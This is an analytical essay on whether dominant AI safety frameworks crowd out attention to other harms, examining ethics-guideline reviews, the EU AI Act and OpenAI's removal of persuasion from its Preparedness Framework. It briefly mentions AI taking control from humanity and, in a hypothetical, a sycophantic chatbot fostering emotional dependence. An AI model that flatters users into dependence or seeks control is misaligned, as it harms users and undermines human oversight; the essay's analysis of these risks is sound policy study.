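# Whether dominant AI safety frameworks crowd out other ways of recognizing harm

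## What crowding out means and how it could be shown

An artificial intelligence (AI) safety framework is a set of rules or principles that specifies which harms from AI count and what someone must do about them. Companies write frameworks for their own models, legislatures pass them as law, and governments and professional bodies publish them as guidance. No framework can list every harm, and drafters tend to include the ones they already know, can test for or fear most.

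Some researchers and campaigners believe that this selection does damage beyond leaving some harms out. Once companies, officials and funders organize their work around a dominant framework, other harms, such as discrimination, manipulation or sexual deepfakes, may lose attention and money they would otherwise have had. Others doubt that this happens, or think that alarm about one harm instead draws attention to the rest.

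### Three kinds of framework

Ethics principles are published statements of values for AI, such as fairness and transparency, usually without enforcement. The White House issued a set of them in 2022, the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. According to *Contesting AI Safety* (Wang, 2024), its principle of "Safe and Effective Systems" ties safety to independent audits, narrow use of data and the prevention of harms such as discrimination. Such a document clearly covers a hiring program that marks down women. It covers a chatbot that helps a stranger plan a mass poisoning less well, because a developer could audit the chatbot for bias, limit its data and still release it.

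Risk-based regulation sorts AI uses by level of risk and sets heavier duties for higher levels. The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, bans a few uses, including some kinds of facial recognition, and sets strict duties for "high-risk" uses such as hiring and credit scoring. This approach works where a harm belongs to a recognizable use, but works poorly for a tool with no fixed use. The same image generator can make an advertisement for one customer and a fake nude picture of a colleague for another. The Act also sets extra duties for the most capable general-purpose models to address "systemic risk", which means a large-scale risk specific to those models.

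OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each have a frontier safety framework, a published policy built on capability thresholds. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a model requires set safeguards. For instance, staff test whether a new model would give real help to someone building a biological weapon. If it would, the company has to tighten security or hold the model back. This design fits discrimination badly because a weak model can discriminate as badly as a strong one, so there is no obvious level of ability at which safeguards should become mandatory.

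These differences concern what counts as safety, as well as which harms are covered. Wang compares the Blueprint with SB 1047, a 2024 California bill, later vetoed, that dealt mainly with mass casualties and very large financial damage. A model could meet the bill's requirements and fail the Blueprint's, or the reverse, even though both sets of requirements are described as safety.

### Crowding out and omission

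Crowding out means that a harm gets less attention, money or action than it would have without the dominant framework. This is much harder to prove than omission, where the framework does not cover the harm. Anyone can establish an omission by reading the text, but proving crowding out requires showing what would have happened without the framework.

The effort spent on a harm may not match its place in a safety framework. A company's threshold policy may leave out discrimination while a civil rights agency pursues discriminatory employers as hard as ever. A harm can also stay on a published list but lose the staff who worked on it.

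In *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2024) offers a simple model of two neighboring fields, A and B, that together make up a larger field, C. Here, A is work on catastrophic risk from AI, B is work on the harms of present systems, and C is all work on AI's consequences for society. If C has a fixed pool of attention and money, every gain for A is an equal loss for B. But interest in A may enlarge the pool, and some of the increase may go to B.

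Suppose that fields A and B each start with 50 units of funding. If the total is fixed and A rises to 80, B falls to 20. If excitement about A instead brings in new funders and the total grows to 140, A can rise to 80 while B rises to 60. B's funding has then grown by a fifth, although its share of the total has dropped from 50 to about 43 percent. A critic could correctly say that B's share fell, and a defender could correctly say that its funding rose. Neither comparison would settle whether A crowded out B, because B might have reached 70 if the new funders had heard about it first.

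Crowding out is also not wrong in itself. If one harm is far graver than another, it may be right to move effort toward it. Häggström therefore treats whether existential risk (the risk that AI takes control from humanity or destroys it) is real as perhaps a more important question than whether attention has shifted. Someone who thinks that risk is imaginary will see any shift toward it as waste.

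### Four routes

The most direct way to crowd out a harm is to define it as out of scope. When the British government announced its AI Safety Summit in September 2023, it set the subject as "frontier AI", which the Edinburgh Futures Institute's *A shrinking path to safety* describes as emerging and future systems not yet in use. By that description, a biased welfare algorithm already running in a city office was out of scope. The exclusion was only partial, however. Fearnley, Cairns and colleagues (2025) note in *Risk of What?* that the summit's own discussion paper included "societal harms" such as bias and disruption to labor markets. In a speech during the summit, US Vice President Kamala Harris also asked, of a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with explicit deepfakes, "is that not existential for her?"

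Crowding out can also happen through measurement, when only what people can test ends up counting. Fearnley and colleagues describe how this happened in system safety, the engineering discipline that grew up around aviation and nuclear power. Its practitioners define risk as the likelihood of a harm combined with its severity, and for decades they counted only physical harm, which is comparatively easy to observe and quantify and which almost everyone agrees is bad. Fearnley and colleagues want to add psychological harm, but not what they call systemic harms, such as entrenched discrimination or the erosion of democratic norms (a different idea from the AI Act's "systemic risk"), because they think existing methods of risk assessment cannot handle them. They assign those harms to "ethical AI", a category wider than "safe AI". They are open about this omission and give reasons for it, but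 whether it leads to systemic harms being neglected depends on whether the people responsible for ethical AI have money and powers comparable to those of the people responsible for safe AI.

Budgets and staff can also shift toward the work a dominant framework favors. Lazar and Nelson (2023), in *AI safety on whose terms?*, observed that large AI companies were reportedly investing heavily in safety research while cutting their "trust and safety" teams, the staff who deal with harms from current products. The timing is consistent with crowding out, but equally consistent with the general round of job cuts in the technology industry in 2022 and 2023. Deciding between these explanations would require knowing what would have happened to those teams anyway.

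The last route is authority, where officials come to treat compliance with the framework as sufficient. Chen (2023), in *The Siren Song of "AI Safety"*, draws an analogy with American policing. The Truman administration promised Black Americans a right to safety from "lawless violence". Chen relies on the political scientist Naomi Murakawa's account, in which this promise steered reform toward better police procedure and left lawful state violence unchallenged. Chen fears that activists who object to surveillance or to the treatment of workers will likewise be left with only audits and risk assessments to argue over. Chen offers no measurements to support this warning. But it applies to broad frameworks as much as narrow ones, since the presidential order that prompted it already covered housing, work and education, so adding more harms to a framework would not address the concern.

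### Issues that never reach a decision

Political scientists argued over a general version of this problem long before AI. Bachrach and Baratz (1963), in *Decisions and Nondecisions*, objected to colleagues who studied power only by watching who won open disputes. Powerful groups can also practice "nondecision-making", which means limiting decisions to "safe" issues by influencing a community's values, myths, institutions and procedures. A grievance then never comes up for decision, which is different from a decision not to act on it.

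Their example comes from a study of a small town under the pseudonym Springdale. The school administrators had real grievances, but they knew that rural values dominated the town, that it settled its business by unanimous vote and that few of its leaders were professionals, so they kept quiet without ever being outvoted. From outside, such a town can look harmonious. In *Agenda Setting in Comparative Perspective*, Baumgartner summarizes the larger worry that an elite can rule behind the appearance of open democratic argument by restricting debate to issues harmless to the powerful.

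The obvious objection is that no one can observe a non-event. Bachrach and Baratz replied that a researcher can still study the process by observing the latent grievance and the "mobilization of bias", the rules and values that hold it down. But Debnam (1975), in *Nondecisions and Power*, argued that the concept of nondecisions had not become a useful analytic tool, partly because it lumped together covert control and a general bias that no one directs. The complaint also applies to AI. A company that drops a harm from its policy to escape a costly duty has done something different from engineers who never noticed the harm because their tests do not detect it, though the harm is missing from the policy in both cases.

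*The Rise and Fall of Social Problems* (Hilgartner and Bosk, 1988) treats public attention as a scarce resource, so one problem can crowd out another without any manipulation. Newspapers, legislatures and other public arenas have finite "carrying capacities", and problems that can sustain drama do better in the competition for room. Geels and Penna, whose 2015 summary of the model appears in the online glossary entry *Celebrity status*, divide problems into a few celebrities, a larger number that professionals and activists keep alive, and a majority on the margins. Human extinction has an advantage over faulty credit scoring in such a contest. But AI harms compete with war and inflation as well as with one another, and an alarm about one of them could win more room for AI as a whole. Hilgartner and Bosk also describe feedback between arenas that makes problems grow. Their model gives a reason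 to look for crowding out among AI harms, but it doesn't establish that it happens.

### The dispute over "AI safety"

Much of the dispute is over who gets to define safety. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues, 2024; first circulated in 2023) describes an "AI safety epistemic community", a group with shared values and shared ways of producing knowledge. Its roots lie in effective altruism (a movement to find out how to do the most good), longtermism (the view that effects on the far future matter greatly to what people should do now) and the study of existential risk. Members sustain it through web forums, career advice, forecasts of AI progress, research papers and prize competitions. In 2022 it also received large sums from the FTX Future Fund, a grant-maker tied to Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, which went bankrupt that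 year. The community's ideas outlasted the fund and soon reached news coverage and policymakers in Europe and the United States.

Lazar and Nelson were writing about the same period, when Britain had just put £100 million into a taskforce on large AI models. They argued that the technical agenda then guiding research priorities could not answer the critical questions, and they called for a "sociotechnical" approach, which examines a model together with the people and institutions around it. Ahmed and colleagues explain well how one meaning of safety gained influence, but they deliberately leave out the parallel community of AI ethics researchers, so we cannot tell from their account whether that community lost anything.

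There is also evidence that the narrow meaning of "AI safety" never described the research itself. *From Doomsday to Due Diligence* (Kasirzadeh, 2025) reports a review of 383 peer-reviewed AI safety papers published up to November 2023. Only a very small fraction dealt explicitly with extinction, and roughly two-thirds proposed or tested concrete ways to reduce a risk. The sample probably makes the field look broader than it is, because it included established safety-engineering outlets, while much of the newest AI safety work appears as preprints and blog posts, as Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) acknowledge in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*. Their own, larger map of the literature shows both divisions and common ground. Kasirzadeh objects mainly that in congressional hearings, on opinion pages and among technology executives, "AI safety" has increasingly come to mean preventing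 extinction.

*What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) distinguishes two rival definitions of the field. Under the "Safety Conception", a research project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from the development and deployment of AI systems. Under the "Catastrophic Conception", the field deals exclusively or primarily with catastrophic harms from future systems. Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that many researchers would endorse the broad definition if asked, but work by the narrow one. The choice of definition affects which projects get priority and which experts governments consult.

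Harding and Kirk-Giannini defend the broad conception on two grounds. First, it better explains why existing safety research forms one field. A language model produces both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because of the text it learned from, and the same techniques for controlling its output apply to both. Second, the broad conception should reduce more harm, because funders and officials would judge each project on its merits. Some may worry that work on catastrophic risks would then suffer, but Harding and Kirk-Giannini reply that it would still take priority wherever its merits justified that, though no longer automatically.

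That second argument rests on imagined research communities. It also assumes that funders could sensibly rank a small chance of catastrophe against a common, modest injustice, which they may not be able to do. Even the broad conception leaves things out, as its defenders accept. Questions about who holds power legitimately, or what justice requires for people an AI system has already injured, are not mainly about reducing harm.

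Häggström doubts that the two sides conflict much. The abstract of the essay's published version, a 2026 book chapter, attributes the perceived conflict mostly to misunderstandings. He observes that demands for the other side to step back come overwhelmingly from AI ethicists, and that safety researchers rarely object to ethics work as such. He also cites two preliminary studies. One, by Grunewald, found that attention and resources for AI ethics grew during 2023, after two widely publicized open letters about the dangers of advanced AI. The other, a survey experiment, also did not support the distraction theory. Häggström, who openly sympathizes with the safety side, calls neither study conclusive and proposes an alliance against "accelerationists", who want AI companies to race ahead unhindered.

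In 2023, though, interest in almost everything about AI was rising, so growth in AI ethics does not show that it grew as much as it would have otherwise. The argument is also harder to apply to frameworks, because Häggström is concerned with public attention, which can expand quickly in a boom. A company's safety team has a limited number of people and a release date, so if its policy requires weapons tests first, the hours left for other tests may be nearly fixed.

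### Three tests

Establishing crowding out in a particular case requires asking which harm the framework left out, whether attention or resources for that harm fell relative to a plausible comparison, and whether another regime acted on it.

Finding what was left out means reading the framework, any earlier versions, and where possible the record of what people actually tested or enforced. Earlier versions are especially useful because if a harm appears in one and is missing from the next, someone probably chose to remove it. This partly answers Debnam's complaint about confusing control with drift.

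A plausible comparison approximates what would have happened without the framework. It might be the trend before adoption, or a similar company or country that adopted something else. Both are imperfect, because trends change for other reasons and no two companies or countries are alike. As in the funding example, amounts and shares both matter, because a falling share of a rising budget is weak evidence of loss.

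The remaining test is whether another safeguard regime covers the harm. A safeguard regime is a body of rules with its own authority, definition of harm and means of enforcement, such as discrimination law or the criminal law on intimate images. If such a regime covers the harm and has the power to act, the framework's omission may be a sensible division of labor. However, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn that when communities split the work neatly, problems at the intersection can go unaddressed. Regimes that share a definition of harm or rely on the same tests may also miss the same harm, which engineers call a common-cause failure.

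The case for crowding out is strongest when a framework omits a harm, attention or resources for that harm have fallen below the level in a credible comparison, and no other regime has made up the difference. The omission is only a gap if attention and resources haven't fallen, and responsibility has simply been transferred if another regime has made up for the fall. Evidence of the fall is usually the hardest to get, because companies seldom publish budgets or staff numbers by type of harm.

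## Ethics principles and the harms they left out

Between about 2016 and 2021, companies, governments and professional bodies published many sets of ethics principles for AI. The Partnership on AI, an association whose members include Amazon, Facebook and Google, issued its tenets in 2016. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) released a statement on algorithms in 2017, and Google and the software company SAP published principles in 2018. In 2019, an expert group appointed by the European Commission published guidelines, and the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, published principles. Output peaked in 2018. *Worldwide AI ethics* (Corrêa, Galvão and colleagues, 2023) collected 200 documents, 61 of them from that year.

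Before legislatures passed AI laws and companies adopted capability thresholds, ethics principles came closest to being a dominant framework. Many groups wrote their own, so researchers could count how often the drafters included or omitted each concern.

### What the documents have in common

Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, made the best-known count of AI ethics guidelines. No database of guidelines existed, so they started from four web pages that listed some, checked up to 200 results for each of six Google searches, and followed references from one document to the next. They kept adding new documents until April 23, 2019, and ended with 84. Companies wrote 19 and government agencies 18. The United States and Britain produced 34 between them, and none came from Africa or South America.

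One researcher then tagged every relevant passage, producing 3,457 tags, 1,180 of them about ethical principles. Two researchers grouped these 1,180 into eleven principles. No principle appeared in all 84 documents, but five appeared in more than half: transparency (73), justice and fairness (68), non-maleficence, meaning the avoidance of harm (60), responsibility (60) and privacy (47). The least common were sustainability (14), dignity (13) and solidarity (6). Solidarity mostly concerned AI's effects on jobs and the need for a social safety net.

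The groups that wrote AI ethics guidelines often used the same words to mean different things. Jobin and colleagues found that companies wrote about discrimination much less than about fairness or bias. Data protection offices and nonprofits were the main groups to propose audits as a way to achieve transparency, while companies mostly proposed technical solutions.

Hagendorff (2020), in *The Ethics of AI Ethics*, compared a smaller, hand-picked set of 22 guidelines and used a stricter rule for counting an issue. A document had to give the issue at least a paragraph, unless the document was so short that it consisted of brief mentions. The two reviews seem to differ widely on some subjects.

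| Subject | Jobin and colleagues, 84 documents | Hagendorff, 22 documents |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness | 68 (81%) | 18 (82%) |
| Transparency | 73 (87%) | 16 (73%) |
| Privacy | 47 (56%) | 18 (82%) |
| Sustainability | 14 (17%) | 16 (73%), counted together with the common good and well-being |
| Solidarity | 6 (7%) | 11 (50%), counted together with inclusion and social cohesion |

Much of the gap on sustainability and solidarity probably comes from how the topics were grouped. A guideline that promised "well-being" without mentioning electricity would still have counted in Hagendorff's sustainability row. How neglected a harm appears therefore depends partly on how the researcher defines the categories.

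Hagendorff's comparison also had a much narrower row for "hidden costs", which covered data labeling, content moderation, energy and raw materials. Only two of the 22 documents were marked as covering any of these, and both were reports by the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry. In Hagendorff's 2019 preprint, which compared 21 documents, only the institute's 2018 report was marked. Hagendorff added its 2019 report later.

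Corrêa and colleagues reviewed 200 documents from 37 countries, in five languages, and sorted their contents into 17 principles. Labor rights, sustainability and truthfulness were among the least cited. They see this as confirming Hagendorff's findings, including a lack of attention to labor rights. Yet Hagendorff's own table lists nine of the 22 guidelines he reviewed as discussing the future of employment or worker rights. This is probably because many drafters worried about jobs that AI might destroy, but very few worried about the people who label data and screen disturbing content to make AI work.

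The guidelines also mostly left out extinction. Hagendorff reported that none of them discussed artificial general intelligence (AI able to do most of what humans can) or its possible dangers, and thought the omission defensible because the technology was speculative. This was not quite accurate, since the sample included OpenAI's charter, which is mainly about that technology, and the Asilomar principles, which call for planning against existential risks. Corrêa and colleagues judged that only about 2 percent of their documents dealt mainly with long-term dangers. Another 52 percent mixed near and distant concerns, a category broad enough to include job losses and environmental damage.

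The dominant framework of those years gave little room to catastrophic risk, the reverse of what critics complained about from 2023 onward. Catastrophic risk still made front pages in 2023, even though most lists of principles had left it out. A harm omitted from a popular framework can evidently still get attention, at least when it has wealthy and well-connected advocates, but data labelers have fewer such advocates.

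### From fairness to a fairness score

Hagendorff noticed that the issues at the top of the table were the ones for which engineers had or could develop technical fixes. Fairness is one example. Suppose a hiring program recommends 30 of every 100 men for interview and 20 of every 100 women. One common measure of fairness is the difference between those rates, here ten percentage points, and an engineer can adjust the program until the difference disappears. When Hagendorff was writing, Google, Microsoft and Facebook had already released software for this kind of work.

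That is progress for the women who would have missed an interview. But the score doesn't account for what the people who labeled the training data earned, how much electricity the training used, or whether the employer should be ranking applicants by machine at all. A company could bring the difference to zero and report that it had put its fairness principle into practice. Measurement can crowd out other harms in this way, by narrowing what a principle covers in practice while its wording stays the same. *Politics by Automatic Means?*, a critique of AI ethics from the viewpoint of the workplace, similarly observes that attempts to put principles into practice have generally stayed within privacy, transparency and discrimination.

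The documents only partly support a stronger version of the argument, which is that no principle covered labor conditions, environmental harm or the choice not to build a system.

AI ethics principles did address some labor issues. The documents that Jobin and colleagues studied included ten principles from UNI Global Union, a federation of trade unions, and public bodies often raised the labor market as a matter of justice. Principles could also be extended to workplaces later. *Applying ethics to AI in the workplace* describes a health and safety scorecard based on Australia's eight AI ethics principles, which the federal government and the state of New South Wales had adopted. But the ethics documents almost never mentioned the labor that goes into AI.

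Few AI ethics guidelines included an environmental principle, and much of what drafters wrote about the environment concerned the good AI could do for it, so they could mention sustainability without acknowledging any harm. Hagendorff points out that guidelines promoted AI as a means to a sustainable society but left out mining, electronic waste and energy use.

The argument is most accurate about the choice not to build. Neither the 11 principles in the 2019 review nor the 17 in the 2023 review include declining to develop a system. There were exceptions in practice. Google withdrew from Project Maven, a US military program, after employees protested, and its 2018 principles listed applications it would not pursue, including weapons. Google dropped that list in February 2025, and no one outside the company had the power to enforce it.

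### The charge of ethics washing

By 2019 the lack of enforcement had produced a backlash. AI Myths' *ethics guidelines will save us* recounts how critics came to see the guidelines as a ruse to avoid regulation and coined the term "AI-ethics-washing". Hagendorff argues that when a company writes and advertises its own guidelines, it suggests to legislators that self-governance makes specific laws unnecessary. The company can also cite its membership in a body like the Partnership on AI whenever someone proposes binding rules. The penalties for breaking a principle, such as a damaged reputation, are weak.

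The charge concerns both motive and effect. The motive is plausible for some companies, though hard to prove. It is even harder to prove the effect, that law arrived later than it otherwise would have. According to figures that Corrêa and colleagues cite, the number of AI-related bills in legislative records rose from one in 2016 to 18 in 2021. The European Commission's expert group published its ethics guidelines in 2019, and the Commission proposed the AI Act two years later. Principles clearly did not stop legislation, but it might have come sooner without them.

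Governments also favored soft rules themselves. Corrêa and colleagues found that only 18.7 percent of the documents governments wrote proposed legally binding regulation. Company lobbying may explain part of that, and so may officials' uncertainty in 2018 about what to prohibit.

Even if ethics washing worked exactly as critics describe, it would be a different failure from crowding out, because it would delay protection against the harms that guidelines list as much as those they omit. Most published guidelines included fairness, but someone turned down for a loan by a biased algorithm in 2019 would have had no claim under any of them.

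### Whether a code changes decisions

*Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, 2018) tested experimentally whether principles influence the people who write software. It used the ACM code, which the ACM had just revised for the first time since 1992. In the experiment, 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers were asked to imagine starting as lead developer at a fictional company. About half read that strong ethical standards were the backbone of the company's culture. The others read that the backbone was the ACM code, saw a short version of it and could open the full text.

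Everyone then read 11 short scenarios and, for each, chose between two actions or answered "unsure". Most of the scenarios came from dilemmas that programmers had described on an online forum, such as how much user data to collect, and the rest came from an earlier study of business students. There was no statistically significant difference in any scenario between people who had seen the code and people who had not, among either students or professionals.

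One scenario resembled the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which engineers programmed diesel cars to pollute less when they detected an inspection. The published counts imply that 21 of the 49 professionals who had seen the code of ethics would have written such software, compared with 21 of the 56 who had not. Knowing about the scandal seemed to matter more. None of the 19 students who mentioned it was willing to write the software, and McNamara and colleagues found that they differed significantly from the other students. But students were not randomly assigned to know about the scandal, and those who follow the news may differ in other ways.

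The experiment can't support the conclusion Hagendorff cites it for, that the effectiveness of ethics codes is "almost zero". The samples were small enough to hide a moderate effect. In the scenario about user data, for instance, 8 of 29 students with the code chose the first option, against 15 of 34 without it, and the professionals' answers differed in the same direction. The control group had also just read about strong ethical standards, which would shrink any difference. Participants only said what they would do, and reading a code once is a poor substitute for years of training or a manager who enforces the rules. Earlier studies in other fields had mixed results. Several found fewer unethical decisions where a code was present, and others found no effect.

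### Whether principles that bind nobody can crowd anything out

A code that barely affects developers' decisions on the issues it covers seems unlikely to draw their effort away from the issues it omits. This is the best reason to doubt that ethics principles crowded out much, at least through the choices of individual developers.

Principles can also have influence when scholars and officials use them to decide which issues the subject covers. *AI ethics with Chinese characteristics?*, a review of Chinese academic papers, found 110 that drew on guidelines to discuss ethical concerns. Of these, 40 referred to the European expert group's guidelines, which had no legal force in China or anywhere else. Almost as many, 37, referred to Isaac Asimov's fictional Three Laws of Robotics, so a citation is a weak sign of influence. Corrêa and colleagues suggest that their 17 principles could show lawmakers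 the minimum that future legislation should protect. A lawmaker who took that advice and began with the most popular principles would carry the drafters' omissions into binding rules.

Research is the other likely channel for crowding out. Hagendorff credits the field with great progress on privacy, fairness and explainability, but judges that it was "massively" falling short on hidden costs and the protection of whistleblowers. We would expect this pattern if popular principles had drawn research effort toward the topics they named. But drafters may instead have listed problems that engineers already knew how to fix, or public scandals may have driven both the principles and the research. Fairness was already among the top principles in 2014, before the boom. Two well-known cases then kept bias and privacy in the news. A 2016 investigation examined COMPAS, software that rated Black defendants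 as more likely to reoffend, and in 2018 the misuse of Facebook data by the firm Cambridge Analytica came to light.

None of these reviews measured money or staff, so they show that the principles left out some harms, but not that attention to those harms fell. Ethics research grew quickly throughout, about fivefold from 2014 by one count that Corrêa and colleagues cite, so work on hidden costs may have grown even if its share fell. The evidence that "fairness" came to mean something narrower in practice is stronger than the evidence for crowding out.

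### UNESCO's longer list

The 2019 consensus also changed over time. In November 2021 the 193 member states of UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, adopted a Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence whose preamble names the environment and ecosystems among the things that AI affects. UNESCO's brochure lists policy chapters on gender equality, culture, labor markets and the environment, alongside familiar subjects such as data governance. UN India's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the Recommendation as giving societies "a basis to accept or reject AI technologies", which comes close to the missing principle about not building. The OECD made a smaller correction in 2024, when it added an explicit reference to environmental sustainability to its principles.

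The popular principles probably did not close off the subject, since diplomats from nearly every country agreed on a longer list, the Recommendation, two years later. But like its predecessors, the Recommendation is weak because implementation is voluntary, according to the OECD's AI policy database entry, *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

UNESCO's main answer to this has been the Readiness Assessment Methodology, a tool for examining how prepared a country is to govern AI ethically. Bangladesh's assessment report appeared in November 2025, and El Salvador's national AI agency worked with UNESCO on another. Ukraine has begun an assessment with the consulting firm PMCG. India released its report at the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in 2026, after consultations with more than 600 people from government, universities, industry and civil society, according to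 Digital Watch's *AI Readiness Assessment Report highlights India's progress and gaps in ethical AI* (2026).

These reports are evidence that governments take part, which most company principles lack, but there is not yet evidence that the added harms receive more money or action. Digital Watch's *UNESCO assessment supports ethical AI roadmap in El Salvador* reports that the assessment credited the country's data protection and cybersecurity laws, which address long-established concerns. India's assessment examined governance, infrastructure and workforce readiness, but a country's workforce can be ready for AI even if its data labelers are badly paid.

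## OpenAI's capability thresholds and the removal of persuasion

Ethics principles rarely stopped anyone from releasing a product. Frontier safety frameworks are meant to, at least for a few harms. OpenAI published its first, the Preparedness Framework, in December 2023, and it tracked persuasion alongside biological weapons. The version that replaced it in April 2025 no longer tracks persuasion.

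### How OpenAI selects risks

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines "severe harm" as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. Staff use their own research and advice from academics, industry bodies and the US government to judge whether a capability creates a real risk of harm on that scale. The capability becomes a "Tracked Category" only if the risk is plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and either instantaneous or irremediable. The three categories that qualified in April 2025 were biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, meaning the ability to speed up AI research.

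Each Tracked Category has two capability thresholds. A model reaches "High" if it significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, and "Critical" if it creates a new kind of threat. Before a release, staff run automated tests, sometimes followed by slower studies with outside experts, and send the results to an internal Safety Advisory Group. A High model needs sufficient safeguards before release, and a Critical one needs them during development. The group makes recommendations to OpenAI's leadership, which decides with oversight from a board committee.

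Help with a biological weapon meets all five criteria fairly easily. "Plausible" means someone can identify a causal path from the model to severe harm. In this case, a person with basic technical training asks the model how to obtain, grow and release a known pathogen, and the model helps whenever a step goes wrong. "Measurable" means tests can closely track the capability that matters. OpenAI uses tests that specialists wrote about five stages of making a biological weapon, including how to fix problems in the laboratory. The harm is severe because the worst pathogens could kill millions.

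A risk is "net new" if the same kind of person could not have caused the harm at the same scale or cost with the tools available in 2021. Some governments could already make such weapons by then, but an amateur generally could not. Finally, a harm is "instantaneous or irremediable" if people feel it immediately or if no feasible measure could remedy it, as when someone releases a contagious pathogen that nobody can recall.

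### Emotional dependence under the same criteria

Suppose instead that millions of people come to depend emotionally on a chatbot that agrees with whatever they tell it. Most lose some sleep or see less of their friends. A few stop treatment, or become more suicidal while talking to the chatbot.

The causal path is plausible for any one of these people, but the harm would have to add up across users to reach thousands of deaths or grave injuries. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users in October 2025, so a hypothetical rate of one additional death or grave injury per 100,000 users a year would mean 8,000 a year. No one has shown that chatbots cause harm at anything like that rate. But OpenAI's definition of severe harm does not require the deaths to happen together, so, read literally, it could include harm from dependence.

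Harm from dependence on chatbots is harder to measure. The world's suicide rate is roughly 9 per 100,000 people a year, and researchers would struggle to detect even one extra death per 100,000, particularly because lonely and distressed people may be more likely to turn to a chatbot. The criterion also calls for tests of capability, but dependence has as much to do with the chatbot's manner, the hours a person spends with it and the person's other circumstances, so an older, weaker model could be more habit-forming than its successor.

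Researchers can study dependence in other ways. In March 2025, OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab published a four-week trial with nearly 1,000 participants, in which heavier daily use was associated with more loneliness and dependence. However, such a trial is slower than an automated test, and it cannot show the effects of a year of use.

Whether the harm is net new is debatable. People became attached to radio hosts and video games long before 2021, and companion chatbots already existed. But hundreds of millions of people could not yet have fluent, personal conversations at any hour for almost no cost. Differences in scale and cost count under OpenAI's wording, so a reasonable committee could decide either way.

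Dependence most clearly fails the last criterion. It builds up over weeks or months, and the company could respond by changing the model or prompting users to take breaks. The harm is irremediable for someone who dies, but the criterion concerns whether the harm as a whole has feasible remedies, even if no one applies them.

### What OpenAI tracked in 2023

The original framework, which OpenAI (2023) labeled a beta version, tracked four categories: cybersecurity, model autonomy, persuasion, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. OpenAI described them as an attempt at the minimal set of "tripwires" for any catastrophe it could reasonably envision.

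OpenAI rated the persuasiveness of its models on four levels. A "low" model was about as persuasive as a low-quality article, and a "medium" one matched an op-ed in a reputable newspaper or a conversation with a randomly chosen person. A "high" model matched a "country-wide change agent" who could dramatically affect elections. A "critical" model could convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest. OpenAI committed to releasing only models that scored medium or below once safeguards were in place.

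This scale did not cover emotional dependence. Its levels measured how well a model could change what people believe and do, and OpenAI's examples were mostly about politics, marketing and scams. When OpenAI removed persuasion, it therefore dropped tests for a related harm, and its framework still did not cover dependence.

The persuasion category had some practical effect. Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* reports that recent models had risen to medium on persuasion by the time of the change. In February 2025, OpenAI released "deep research", a tool that writes long reports from web sources, to ChatGPT users only. It kept the underlying model out of its API, the service through which other companies build on its models, while it reconsidered how to assess persuasion. Two months later it removed the category, and in June it offered deep research models through the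 API. OpenAI might have done this even if it had kept the category, after devising better tests, but this is a rare documented case of the category delaying a release.

### The reasons OpenAI gave

OpenAI explained the removal in one paragraph of the new framework. It argued that many of the challenges around persuasion need solutions "at a systemic or societal level" and that persuasion risks did not fit the criteria for inclusion. It did not specify which criterion they failed.

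The bar for severe harm only partly explains the removal of persuasion. The 2023 version included persuasion even though a footnote already defined catastrophic risk as hundreds of billions of dollars in damage or the severe harm or death of many people. Changing "many" to "thousands" raised the bar, but the new set of criteria was the larger change. OpenAI acknowledged that Meta's framework had partly informed those criteria.

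OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), which announced the new version, said the company would instead handle persuasion through its Model Spec (published rules for how its models should behave), restrictions on using its tools for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse, including covert influence operations. The framework also mentioned OpenAI's support for state bills on content provenance (information showing where a picture or video came from).

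These measures mostly target propaganda. A provenance label can warn a voter that a video of a candidate came from an AI system, but it doesn't help someone confiding in ChatGPT, who already knows that an AI system is writing the replies. OpenAI said it would keep studying the "relational capabilities" of its models, including their effects on emotional well-being, but it set no threshold at which it would hold back a release.

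### The case for a high bar

Sandhini Agarwal, a safety researcher at OpenAI, told Axios that the framework's purpose was "to focus on catastrophic risks" and that it was "not the be-all, end-all of safety at OpenAI". Similarly, the framework states that a high bar ensures the worst risks get attention in proportion to their size. This concern is sensible when testers' time is limited, and a policy that can stop a release needs triggers that people agree on.

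Persuasion is a poor trigger in some respects. An AI safety researcher outside OpenAI, who spoke anonymously to Goldman and Kahn (2025) for *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, found it reasonable to handle malicious persuasion through terms of service. The researcher pointed out that persuasion is hard to evaluate before release and that its effects are more mixed than those of help with a chemical attack. As an example of a benefit, Goldman and Kahn cite a finding by researchers at Cornell and MIT that conversations with a chatbot led people to question conspiracy theories, though the same ability could presumably draw people into them.

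A persuasion score also leaves out much of what makes propaganda work. A model might write better op-eds than most journalists and still change few votes if its user has no way to reach many readers. Propaganda's effect depends on audience, trust and repetition, which OpenAI can observe better after release than before.

Some of OpenAI's critics accepted this decision. Zach Stein-Perlman, who calls the company "very untrustworthy on AI safety" in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, nevertheless thought that dropping persuasion "seems right". Stein-Perlman was somewhat worried about models that manipulate or deceive, but less worried about models that change people's views, which OpenAI had focused on. That distinction suggests replacing the old test with a better one, but OpenAI did not do so in April 2025.

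### Objections, including from people worried about catastrophe

Several of the people who most fear catastrophe did not welcome the removal of persuasion, as would be expected if the focus on catastrophe had simply pushed it aside. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, takes the risk of human extinction seriously. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* (2025), he called the inclusion of persuasion one of the best features of the first framework and said he was "definitely not okay" with its removal.

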